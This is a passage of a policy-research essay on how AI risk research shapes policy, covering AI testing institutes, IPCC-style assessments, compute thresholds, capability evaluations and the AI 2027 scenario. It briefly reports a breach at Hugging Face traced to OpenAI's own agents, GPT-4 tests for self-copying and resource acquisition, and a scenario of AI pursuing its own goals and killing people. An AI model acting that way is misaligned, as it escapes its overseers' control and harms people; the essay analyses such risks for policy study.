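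Embedding evaluators inside a company could reduce this problem, because they can study its procedures and incentives as well as its models. METR's work at Anthropic covers the company's practices, but OpenAI's first projects mostly don't, so they are closer to ordinary testing with better access.

It is also unclear how much the testing bodies have reduced the adoption of other analyses. Arguments about competition or concentrated power were hard to turn into rules before any testing institute existed, and Kingdon would have expected them to be hard to get adopted anyway. International assessment panels can review such arguments without running tests, but they usually have no access to unreleased models.

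More worryingly, officials may treat testing as a substitute for other action, which could close a policy window early. In September 2026 Britain had an institute but still no government bill on advanced models. The institute may have made a law seem less urgent, but the government also wanted AI companies to invest in Britain, which would have been a reason to delay anyway.

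## What does the IPCC's record suggest for scientific assessments of AI?

Testing bodies measure what a model can do, but officials also need those results combined with other research, including arguments about risks that no test covers. A scientific assessment does this by having experts review existing research in an organized way and write up the results for decision-makers. The best-known assessments come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988. In December 2018, Canada and France announced an International Panel on AI modeled on the IPCC, which became the Global Partnership on AI. Rishi Sunak announced another expert panel modeled on the IPCC at the Bletchley summit in 2023.

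### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC does no research of its own. A report starts with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline for the member governments to approve. Governments and observer organizations nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses among the nominees. The authors, who are volunteers, send a first draft to other experts, then a revised draft to both experts and governments. Review editors check that the authors have dealt with every comment. For the 2021 volume on physical science, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 publications and answered about 78,000 comments.

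IPCC authors have to use a fixed vocabulary to say how sure they are. *Confidence* runs from very low to very high and depends on the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence. *Likelihood* terms stand for probability ranges, so "very likely" means at least 90 percent and "unlikely" means no more than 33 percent. Authors should use a likelihood term only if they can estimate a probability. Readers don't always interpret these terms as intended. In a 2009 study by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, American volunteers who read sentences from an IPCC report typically took "very likely" to mean well below 90 percent. Their interpretations were closer to the IPCC's definitions when the numbers were printed beside the words.

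In the last step, government delegates meet for a week or more and approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. The lead authors are in the room and can refuse wording that contradicts the chapters. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without editing them. The rules call for consensus. If delegates can't reach it, the IPCC has to explain the differing views and record them if a government asks. The whole cycle takes five to seven years, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024).

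### What approval buys and what it costs

A government that has approved a sentence cannot easily claim later that it never accepted the science. Its officials have also spent days asking the authors what the sentence means. Pouget and colleagues think this process is valuable in itself, because the same officials take part in other negotiations.

But approving an IPCC summary does not commit governments to act on it. In October 2018, the IPCC's member governments approved the summary of its report on the effects of 1.5°C of global warming. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Poland, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report.

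Governments can also remove content from the summaries. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, was a lead author of the 2014 volume on cutting emissions. He complained publicly that delegates had cut about three-quarters of the summary's section on international cooperation, because any text that made even one government uncomfortable had to be removed. The material stayed in the full chapter, which few ministers would read.

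The IPCC's procedure is also slow, and Oweke notes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicized. Slowness would do more damage in assessments of AI, because a five-year-old account of AI would predate ChatGPT, while an account of climate physics that old is still mostly right.

### How much influence did environmental assessments have?

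Some uses of IPCC reports are easy to trace. A week after the 1.5°C report appeared, British ministers asked their official advisers, the Climate Change Committee, whether to tighten the national emissions target. The committee relied heavily on the report in recommending net zero emissions by 2050, and Parliament made that target law in June 2019. This is close to instrumental use, but it is unclear whether Britain would have adopted the target without the report. Governments had invited the IPCC to write it when they adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, so they already had some interest in the answer, and there were large climate protests in London while ministers considered the committee's advice.

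The IPCC is also an unusually successful example. Mitchell, Clark and colleagues concluded in *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006) that many such assessments had little effect. The UN Environment Programme's *Global Biodiversity Assessment* of 1995, which ran to more than 1,000 pages, disappointed its sponsors. The governments that belonged to the biodiversity convention had not asked for it, and many saw no reason to treat it as theirs. Influence also varied by audience. In a chapter on India, Frank Biermann described experts and officials who distrusted the early IPCC reports because few people from developing countries had helped write them.

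Mitchell and colleagues attributed the differences to how salient, credible and legitimate each audience found an assessment, and they thought the process of producing it mattered as much as the final document. Two of the editors, Clark and Cash, had helped develop that theory in the same research program, so the book is more an illustration of the theory than a test of it. The finding that many assessments failed is more secure because it doesn't depend on the theory's explanation for the failures.

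### Ozone and acid rain

In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. Over the next decade several national bodies assessed the evidence and reached somewhat different conclusions, so each side could quote the one it preferred. In 1986 NASA, the World Meteorological Organization and other agencies published a joint assessment by about 150 scientists from 11 countries. Edward Parson argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that this assessment limited what negotiators could plausibly claim about the science. In September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which restricted CFCs.

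The Protocol also required new assessments at least every four years, timed to inform reviews of the limits. On the technology panels, engineers from companies that used CFCs worked out which products could do without them, and how soon. Negotiators needed this information, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase out the main CFCs entirely.

But ozone was a comparatively easy problem. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the substitutes. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 had also alarmed the public, although scientists had not yet established its cause when governments signed the Protocol.

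The American assessment of acid rain, by contrast, had little to offer on the questions Congress had to decide. Congress set up the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) in 1980, and over ten years it spent more than $500 million and produced respected research on lakes, forests and air chemistry. But NAPAP put most of its money into natural science, while Congress had to decide how many tons of sulfur dioxide to cut, from which power plants, and at whose expense. NAPAP published its final integrated assessment in 1991, after President George H. W. Bush had signed the acid rain law in November 1990. The law let power plants trade emission permits, an idea that Stavins had promoted in *Project 88*, a much shorter report he directed for two senators.

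The statute did use one NAPAP product, the emissions inventory. Officials needed each plant's 1985 emissions rate to work out its permits, and the law requires them to take that rate from the inventory.

AI assessments could fail in the same way. A thorough review of dangerous capabilities would be of limited help to a legislature deciding which companies a rule should cover, and a reliable register of the largest models might get more use.

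### Three designs for AI

The table compares the IPCC with three assessments of AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, has had a leading role in all three.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Review research on climate change and responses to it | Review research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | Review research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Set priorities for technical research on AI safety |
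| Authorship | Hundreds of volunteers, mostly government nominees | Writers whom the chair selects | 40 members with three-year terms | 14-person steering committee and over 100 contributors |
| Government role | Approve the outline and the summary | Britain commissioned it; some 30 countries can comment | Appoint the members but do not approve findings | Singapore organizes it and has a seat on the committee |
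| Speed | Five to seven years | About a year, with shorter updates | Yearly, with briefs in between | About a year |
| Main doubt about independence | Governments edit the summary | One person has the final say, and one government set the rules | Members' and funders' interests | Employees of AI companies help to write it |

The International AI Safety Report came out of the Bletchley summit. The UK government commissioned it, Bengio chaired it, and an international panel of government representatives oversaw the work. Pouget and colleagues thought the interim version of May 2024 was the most important step so far toward a shared understanding of advanced AI, but they also listed its limits. It covered only general-purpose systems, only risks, and only published sources, and most of the participating countries were rich. The UK had given the chair full editorial control. Representatives could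 record a dissent, and Ireland's representative did, calling the general tone "excessively negative".

Even a yearly schedule is slow for AI. The first full International AI Safety Report was finished in early December 2024 and published in late January 2025. Between those dates, OpenAI announced much stronger results from a new model, so Bengio added a note about them. In the autumn of 2025, his team began publishing short updates between editions.

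The Singapore Consensus has a narrower aim. Researchers drafted it after a conference that Singapore's government organized in April 2025, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) updated it after a second one. Contributors to the new edition came from 13 countries and included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. They could agree on a good deal because they were discussing what to study, which they considered a mutual interest even for competitors. Someone who doubts that AI will escape human control can still support research on how to detect such an escape, so a legislator can infer less from the agreement about how worried to be.

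A companion report comes closer to what officials need. It sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access its task requires and making sure people can interrupt it. It also compares relevant rules in the United States, China, Singapore and the EU.

### The UN panel's first year

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel worked, while richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. The founding resolution left the panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs to write most of its procedural rules, a job that member governments do in the IPCC.

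More than 2,600 people applied for the 40 seats, and no country could have more than two, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a list, and the General Assembly approved it on February 12, 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving a Russian nominee (Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*). Guterres hoped the panel would let every country take part in debates about AI on an equal footing, whatever its technical capacity (Euronews, 2026).

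Funding was a problem from the start because governments had told the UN to support the panel within existing resources. When Guterres announced his list at a press conference, a journalist reminded him that the UN was talking about running out of money in July. The panel later named Germany, Japan, Spain and the private Omidyar Network Fund as donors.

The panel published its preliminary report on July 1, four months after its first meeting, and plans a comprehensive one for 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026)). The panel warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities and that policymakers who wait for clear evidence may be too late to act on it, much as Casper and colleagues had argued. The report was meant to inform a meeting of governments in Geneva on July 6 and 7, so delegates had less than a week to read it.

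Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) responded quickly, arguing on July 8 in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had not shown how it stayed independent of companies and governments. They noted that the panel warned against relying on developers' tests of their own systems but took much of its evidence about capabilities from developers. They also asked why it had emphasized catastrophic risk over the harms of existing systems, a choice that matched the research interests of some prominent members. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the critics were not hostile to the idea.

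Others objected to its framing. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticized its definition of AI for leaving out the people who design and train the systems. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argued that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is a political choice, even for a panel with a "strictly scientific" mandate. This is also true of the IPCC, but governments approve the outlines of its reports and so share responsibility for such choices.

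In September, nine weeks after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released a brief on the breach, which it announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The IPCC could not have approved an outline in that time. But the brief was an unedited advance version, and Oweke points out that the panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

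In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, published four days later by the British outlet Byline Times, Ahmed (2026) alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. The UN requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, adds that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on safeguards where necessary, including recusal. He also questions whether anyone checks how Bengio's many official roles interact.

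These accounts are compatible, because declaring and managing a conflict of interest does not remove it. Outsiders need the declarations to judge how well the UN managed the conflicts, and Tucker and colleagues had complained in July that the panel's report contained none. The IPCC does not publish its authors' declarations either. A standing committee reviews them in confidence, while the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The UN panel has more reason than the IPCC to follow the medicines agency, because AI companies employ so many of the leading researchers and hold so much of the evidence.

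### Have governments used these reports?

The United States has most of the leading AI developers, but its government has backed neither of the main assessments, the UN panel and the latest Safety Report. It supported the first full edition of the report, but when the second came out in February 2026, Bengio confirmed to TIME that the United States had declined to back it. No assessment procedure could have forced the government to endorse the findings, but the IPCC and the independent panel would have handled its objections differently. Under the IPCC's rules, American delegates could have bargained over every line of a summary, which might have produced weaker text that the government found harder to disown. The independent panel could publish without American consent, but the government was then free to ignore its findings.

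The clearest link between one of these reports and a law is in California. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise him on advanced AI. Their June 2025 report cited the International AI Safety Report repeatedly and recommended transparency rules, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. That September, Newsom signed SB 53, which adopted versions of all three and referred to the group's work in its text. But the academics also cited many other sources, and all three ideas were older than the Safety Report. The Safety Report probably gave them a respectable source to cite for what they wanted to say about risk, and it may not have changed their recommendations.

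Other documents mention the Safety Report but contain no decisions based on it. Governments welcomed the interim version at the Seoul summit in 2024, and the Singapore Consensus describes itself as a complement to the report. These mentions reach at most the "reference" stage on Knott and Wildavsky's ladder of research use.

The UN panel is too new to judge by its effects on law. Its September brief probably did not prompt the AI incident channel between the United States and China, which the two governments announced only four days later. Earlier research may have influenced the panel's design. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (May 2025) recommended special reports on timely topics as well as an annual report, and the panel can now write such briefs. But a draft of the resolution had already asked for "timely and responsive outputs",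 so the idea was under discussion before the paper came out.

### One report, two reports or none

In August 2024, Pouget and colleagues thought no single institution could do all the work of assessing AI. An assessment that involves every government is slower and vaguer, but governments are less likely to accept one that leaves them out. They proposed two reports. The UN would run a broad assessment over several years, with governments closely involved, as in the IPCC. A separate body would publish a yearly report by independent scientists on the risks of the most advanced systems. They suggested the network of AI safety institutes, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, or the International Science Council as possible hosts for the yearly report.

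Pouget and colleagues had warned that a scientist-led process at the UN would dilute the material on risk and lack the legitimacy that government involvement brings. The UN then built something close to this. Its panel is independent of governments and reports every year, but it covers benefits and harms of all kinds outside the military. The material on risk does not seem to have been diluted so far, since critics accuse the panel of dwelling too much on catastrophe. The American vote suggests that the concern about legitimacy was more reasonable, although the current administration probably would not have accepted an IPCC-style body either.

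The two reports would also need to be independent of each other for the second to add much. Bengio has served as co-chair of one and chair of the other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated groups. His last documented term as chair of the Safety Report ended in March 2026, and Kahl found no record of a renewal.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argued against creating any such body. Its *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, a response to Sunak's announcement in 2023, accuses the IPCC of exaggerating risks, pressing scientists to conform, and letting governments fill author teams with ideological allies. It also warns that an AI panel could grow into a body that approves models before companies may sell them.

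The IPCC's history gives little support to the last fear. In almost four decades the IPCC has never acquired power over any product, and the UN panel's mandate excludes regulation. The complaint about author teams applies to any body whose members are nominated by governments, and the Safety Report avoids it only by letting one chair choose the team. Critics disagree about whether the IPCC exaggerates. Pouget and colleagues mention the accusation that it has been too optimistic about climate impacts for the sake of political compromise. The charge of conformity is the most serious one for AI, and people with very different politics make it. Tucker and colleagues, who want more attention to AI's present harms, also accuse the UN panel of smoothing over disagreement.

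### What consensus does to speculative claims

In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to understate future harm. Scientists value restraint and skepticism, and they lose more standing for raising a false alarm than for failing to warn of a real danger. Having to agree on a text as a group adds to the effect, because members drop whatever they cannot all defend.

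Their main example was sea level rise. The IPCC's 2007 assessment projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimeters by the 2090s. Ice sheets in Greenland and Antarctica might also slide into the sea faster as they warm, but the IPCC could not agree on how to model this and left most of it out of the range. It disclosed the omission in the text, but many readers remembered only the numbers. The next assessment, in 2013, included an estimate for faster ice flow and gave higher figures.

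One weakness of the argument is that Brysse and colleagues looked mainly at projections that turned out too low. The same 2007 assessment contained a famous error in the other direction, a claim that the Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. But that error came from careless sourcing in a long chapter, not from the considered judgment of the whole group, so it is only weak evidence against the idea that consensus makes groups cautious.

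If Brysse and colleagues are right, the effect should be stronger for AI. Climate scientists who disagree about ice sheets still agree on the physics and can measure the ice. Researchers who disagree about whether an AI system will one day resist its makers have no comparable record, and may disagree about what would count as evidence. A panel that reported only what everyone accepted would include present harms but omit most of the scenarios that AI risk analyses examine. Officials might then mistake silence about a risk for a judgment that the risk is small.

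Calibrated language is one remedy. Under IPCC guidance, authors should reserve low-confidence findings for areas of major concern and explain why they include them. In 2021, the IPCC used this approach to add the ice sheets back to its sea-level findings. It stated with *low confidence* that a rise approaching two meters by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high, and all the governments approved the statement. A panel on AI could treat loss of control the same way, by saying that the evidence is limited, that experts disagree, and that the harm would be severe. It would have to be careful with likelihood terms, because readers could mistake a made-up probability for a measured one.

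Another remedy is to print minority views. In 2007, Michael Oppenheimer, one of Brysse's co-authors, and others argued that consensus had helped establish that the climate was changing, but that policymakers now also needed to hear about less likely but more damaging possibilities. Ireland's dissent from the Safety Report shows that a short minority statement need not delay publication.

The *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its content as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse on every point. This makes speculative risks easier to include, because one or two skeptics cannot keep a claim out. But readers cannot tell which claims some members rejected, or how many rejected them. Tucker and colleagues asked the panel to publish its threshold for consensus, present competing positions with their reasons, and use calibrated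 language.

The panel's September brief on the breach at Hugging Face separated what the incident had shown from what might happen with more capable agents. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems would stay controllable. The press release was less restrained and said that the traditional model of safeguarding was "unravelling". At an event the same day, panel members criticized apocalyptic talk about AI, and Bengio said that experts still disagree about what can be "plausibly extrapolated" from the evidence (The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*). So this panel does not obviously err on the side of least drama, although it had a real incident to write about, and one brief is a small sample.

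An AI company with an employee on a panel could also abuse minority views by citing a formal dissent as proof that the question was open, much as tobacco companies used dissenting scientists. A panel can reduce that risk by requiring dissenters to present their evidence and disclose their interests along with their conclusions, which is easier if it already publishes all members' declarations of interest.

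## How well do these theories explain four AI risk analyses?

An idea can also enter policy without a scientific assessment. In July 2023, a group of researchers suggested, as an example, that governments could single out AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An American executive order used that number less than four months later. Three other analyses seem to have fared differently. In May 2023, researchers proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and the leading developers now have policies built around such tests. The vice president of the United States read *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper arguing that people could lose influence over society without any AI system rebelling, is known mostly among researchers.

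It is easy to fit a theory to a known outcome, so it helps to set out the tests first. Studies of research use suggest that an analysis will do well if its intended users employ people who can follow it and know its authors. Kingdon would ask whether it contains a measure that officials could write into a rule, and whether a policy window was open. Baumgartner and Jones would expect even an analysis that only diagnosed a problem to matter if it changed how people generally saw AI and got new institutions involved in the subject. Guston, Cash and Clark would look for an intermediary, and for users who found the analysis relevant, believable and fair. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith would expect committed opponents to resist it, and a change of government to put it at risk. We already know roughly how the cases turned out, which probably makes the theories look better than they would have at the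 time.

### Training-compute thresholds

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, which developers can count. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an A100, a common data-center chip, which can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ calculations in a week. Reaching 10²⁶ would take about 10,000 of these chips running at top speed for a year. Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, sometimes in ways their developers did not predict. A threshold on training computation therefore lets a regulator identify the models most likely to be dangerous before anyone has tested them.

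In *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues offered a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations as "one simple approach". They warned that any definition would probably cover too many models, and that someone could take a freely available model below the threshold and train it past it. That September, Alstott (2023), a former White House official who had moved to the RAND Corporation, proposed to the Senate that developers of models above the same threshold should have to protect them from theft and submit them to independent assessment. His written testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, does not credit *Frontier AI Regulation*, so he may have got the number elsewhere.

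| Date | Document | Threshold (operations) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | *Frontier AI Regulation* | 10²⁶, as an example | Research paper |
| September 19, 2023 | Alstott's Senate testimony | 10²⁶ | Proposal |
| October 30, 2023 | US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked January 2025 |
| November 28, 2023 | Draft of the EU AI Act | 10²⁶ | Changed in December |
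| June 2024 | EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Law; these duties began in August 2025 |
| September 2024 | California's SB 1047 | 10²⁶ and a training cost above $100 million | Vetoed |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | 10²⁶, with most duties only for firms with revenue above $500 million | Law since January 2026 |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Law, amended in 2026; takes effect January 2027 |

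RAND's part in the executive order is fairly well documented, though the fullest account is hostile. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz noted that RAND's chief executive had acknowledged helping with the order. A RAND spokesperson described the help as initial recommendations. Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts, especially for the section that contains the threshold. Even if RAND gave only initial recommendations, this is a good case of instrumental use.

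Cruz also overstated the match when he claimed that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. Alstott wanted an independent review that could hold back an unsafe model, much as the federal government reviews rocket launches. The order only required developers to tell the government about their largest models, how they secured them, and what their safety tests had found.

It is less clear how the idea got into the EU's AI Act. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating draft, used 10²⁶ and added a separate test based on the number of business users. Less than two weeks later, negotiators settled on 10²⁵ after debating figures as low as 10²¹, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*. That commentary traces the idea to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research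 organization, and to the July paper. But the American order came out four weeks before the draft, so negotiators could have copied 10²⁶ from it without reading any research.

Bargaining mattered too. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* describes the provisional deal on these models as close to a Commission compromise. Spain, then chairing the Council, wanted stricter rules for the most powerful models, while France, Germany and Italy preferred codes of conduct to rules. A numerical threshold suits that kind of negotiation because the parties can raise or lower it until enough of them agree.

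The tenfold difference between the American and European thresholds mattered in practice. As *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out, 10²⁶ was about five times the computation behind GPT-4, so the executive order covered no known model when Biden signed it. The EU's threshold covered GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it had expected. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he had an interest in where the threshold was set, but his prediction looks sound. The law professor Philipp Hacker thought the EU's threshold was too high. The day after the deal, Hacker (2023) said that even models at 10²⁴ were too risky to leave to self-regulation.

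Fixed thresholds also become outdated quickly. Heim and Koessler estimate that training computation grows about fourfold a year, or tenfold in 20 months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reported estimates of about 30 public models above 10²⁵ and two above 10²⁶ in April 2025, and gave median forecasts of 165 and 81 by the end of 2028. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update its threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

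The officials who adopted the threshold left some basic questions open. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that the American order did not specify whether fine-tuning, the extra training a model gets after its main run, counts toward the threshold. The EU's law does count it.

Most of the theories would have predicted this success. Alstott knew the White House from working there. The launch of ChatGPT had opened a policy window, and the threshold was about as easy to write into a rule as anything in AI policy. A developer can estimate the number before training starts, a regulator can check it against records from the company that supplied the chips, and small firms and universities fall well below the threshold. RAND could act as an intermediary, and Baumgartner and Jones can account for the speed. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith would have expected the revocation,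 because the order depended on one coalition holding the presidency.

Weiss's account of knowledge creep fits less well, since she thought influence usually took years. Researchers had been charting the growth of training computation since at least 2018, but going from a paper to an order took less than four months. Credibility, as Cash and colleagues meant it, did not seem to require much research either. Heim and Koessler observed in 2024 that regulators increasingly relied on compute thresholds, though little had been written about them.

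Legitimacy is harder to judge. Cruz attacked RAND for taking money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the research on AI risk, and for having links to AI companies. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* criticizes another think tank with similar links, but cautions that such ties do not show that anyone dictated officials' opinions. The Republican platform had promised to repeal the order before Cruz wrote his letter, so RAND's reputation probably had little to do with the order's fate.

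The best rival explanation is that governments would have chosen some compute threshold anyway. Officials who wanted to regulate the next generation of models in late 2023 had few other things to measure. There was no agreed way to test capabilities, and a model has no users to count before its release. Compute limits were also a familiar approach, because American export controls had limited chip performance since October 2022. The exact number was less inevitable, since *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), published in the same month as the order, suggested starting at the level of GPT-4, which would have been several times lower. The researchers may therefore have changed only the exact threshold and the month it was adopted.

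Once the 10²⁶ threshold existed, others copied it. Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 included its focus on the largest and most expensive models, which he said could give the public a false sense of security. By then Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face had also said, in KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, that the metric was starting to become obsolete. In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) called 10²⁶ a standard. Newsom signed SB 53, which used the same number, a year after his veto, and New York followed. These later adoptions are weak evidence that the research persuaded each legislature, because a legislator can simply use the number in the previous bill.

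### Dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do serious harm, either through misuse or by acting on its own. METR, then called ARC Evals, ran an early one on GPT-4 before its release to see whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. OpenAI described the work in March 2023 and said the model had been ineffective at the task.

Two months later, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and 20 co-authors published *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*. They listed nine capabilities to test for, including cyberattacks, manipulating people and helping to obtain weapons. They also proposed that companies use the results in deciding whether to continue training a model, whether to release it, and how well to guard it. The co-authors included employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, so several of the intended users helped to write the paper.

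Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023, the day Alstott testified. The policy committed the company to stronger safeguards if tests showed more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for its expertise and for the framework that had inspired the policy. Developers rarely acknowledge outside influence so explicitly. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish their own frameworks.

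Two of Shevlane's co-authors took the idea into government. Paul Christiano went to the American institute, and Jade Leung, who was at OpenAI when the paper came out, became chief technology officer of the British one. But the British institute began as a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023, a month before the paper, as Araujo and colleagues record. The paper could therefore have influenced what the taskforce did, but not the decision to create it.

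These frameworks count as instrumental use if they affect decisions, and there is at least one good example. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with tighter security and stronger filters against requests about biological and other weapons. It said it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need these protections, but could no longer rule this out through testing. Parts of the practice have since become compulsory. The EU's AI Act requires providers above its threshold to evaluate their models, and SB 53 requires large developers in California to publish how they assess whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe.

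Cohen and Levinthal's work on absorptive capacity predicts that developers with safety researchers would adopt these tests first, and they did. Kingdon would have expected a measure to succeed if specialists had already tried it on a real model. Guston's theory fits particularly well because ARC Evals produced test results that researchers, companies and officials could all use. Punctuated equilibrium explains less, because the companies adopted the tests without any new institution taking over the subject.

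There is a strong case that companies would have adopted this kind of testing without the paper. Developers already searched their models for faults before release, and the GPT-4 test came first. Shevlane and colleagues may mainly have supplied a name and a structure for something the companies were starting to do. The companies also had a selfish reason to adopt it. In July 2023 seven of them promised the White House that they would test for risks such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a company can use its own safety policy to argue against stricter rules. That would make the frameworks partly symbolic. Anthropic's precautions in 2025 cost money and annoyed some users, which suggests the frameworks are not purely symbolic, but they are one decision by one company.

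Thresholds and evaluations also shared some of their authors, their policy window and eventually some of their laws, so they should not be counted as two separate successes. Heim and Koessler argue that computation should serve only as a first filter, after which evaluations help to decide what a developer must do, and the EU's law works roughly this way. This division makes sense because, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains, evaluations relate more closely to danger but are expensive, have no common standard, and cannot easily prove that a model lacks a capability. Anderljung and Leung, among others, belonged to both groups of researchers, whose papers came out six weeks apart.

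### AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story in which an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, automates its own AI research, a Chinese rival steals its model, and OpenBrain's systems start to pursue their own goals. In one ending the race continues and AI kills nearly everyone, while in the other OpenBrain slows down and people survive, but a small committee ends up with enormous power. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, resigned from OpenAI in 2024. He had also co-authored Shevlane's 2023 analysis, which developers adopted, whereas the effect of *AI 2027* is much harder to see.

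There is good evidence that an important official read the paper. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* that he had read it. Douthat, who had just interviewed Kokotajlo on his podcast, asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too.

The evidence that *AI 2027* changed a decision is much weaker. Three months before the interview, Vance had told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. In July the administration published an AI Action Plan that mostly aimed to speed up development. It also included research on controlling AI systems and government tests of advanced models for threats to national security. A reader of *AI 2027* might have wanted both, but the federal institute was already testing models under Biden, and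 the plan does not mention *AI 2027*.

On Knott and Wildavsky's ladder, Vance's remark shows reception and probably cognition, so by itself it is evidence of attention rather than uptake. Private use is possible, but written evidence of it could take years to appear. The Presidential Records Act covers a vice president's papers, which the public cannot request until five years after the administration ends, in this case 2034 at the earliest.

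Kingdon would have predicted this pattern. *AI 2027* says that its slower ending is not a recommendation and leaves policy proposals for later work, so an official who finished it in April 2025 had no proposal to enact. Many AI risk analyses share this limitation. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, separates research that clarifies problems from research that prescribes policy, and finds that the first kind has been better organized.

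Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith would also have predicted it, but for a different reason. When asked about pausing, Vance treated the risk as part of the race with China, which was how his administration already saw AI. Plenty in the scenario supports that reading, including the theft. An intermediary might have urged him to consider the other half of the argument, but he seems to have found the paper through the press.

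Baumgartner and Jones would have been more optimistic, since a vivid story could plausibly change the general picture of a technology. Their theory may still prove right in this case. But the new picture would also have to spread beyond people who already followed the subject, and any change in official attitudes since April 2025 could equally be due to better models and real accidents. A minister who talks about AI systems that improve themselves may have got the idea from AI companies rather than from Kokotajlo.

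### Gradual Disempowerment

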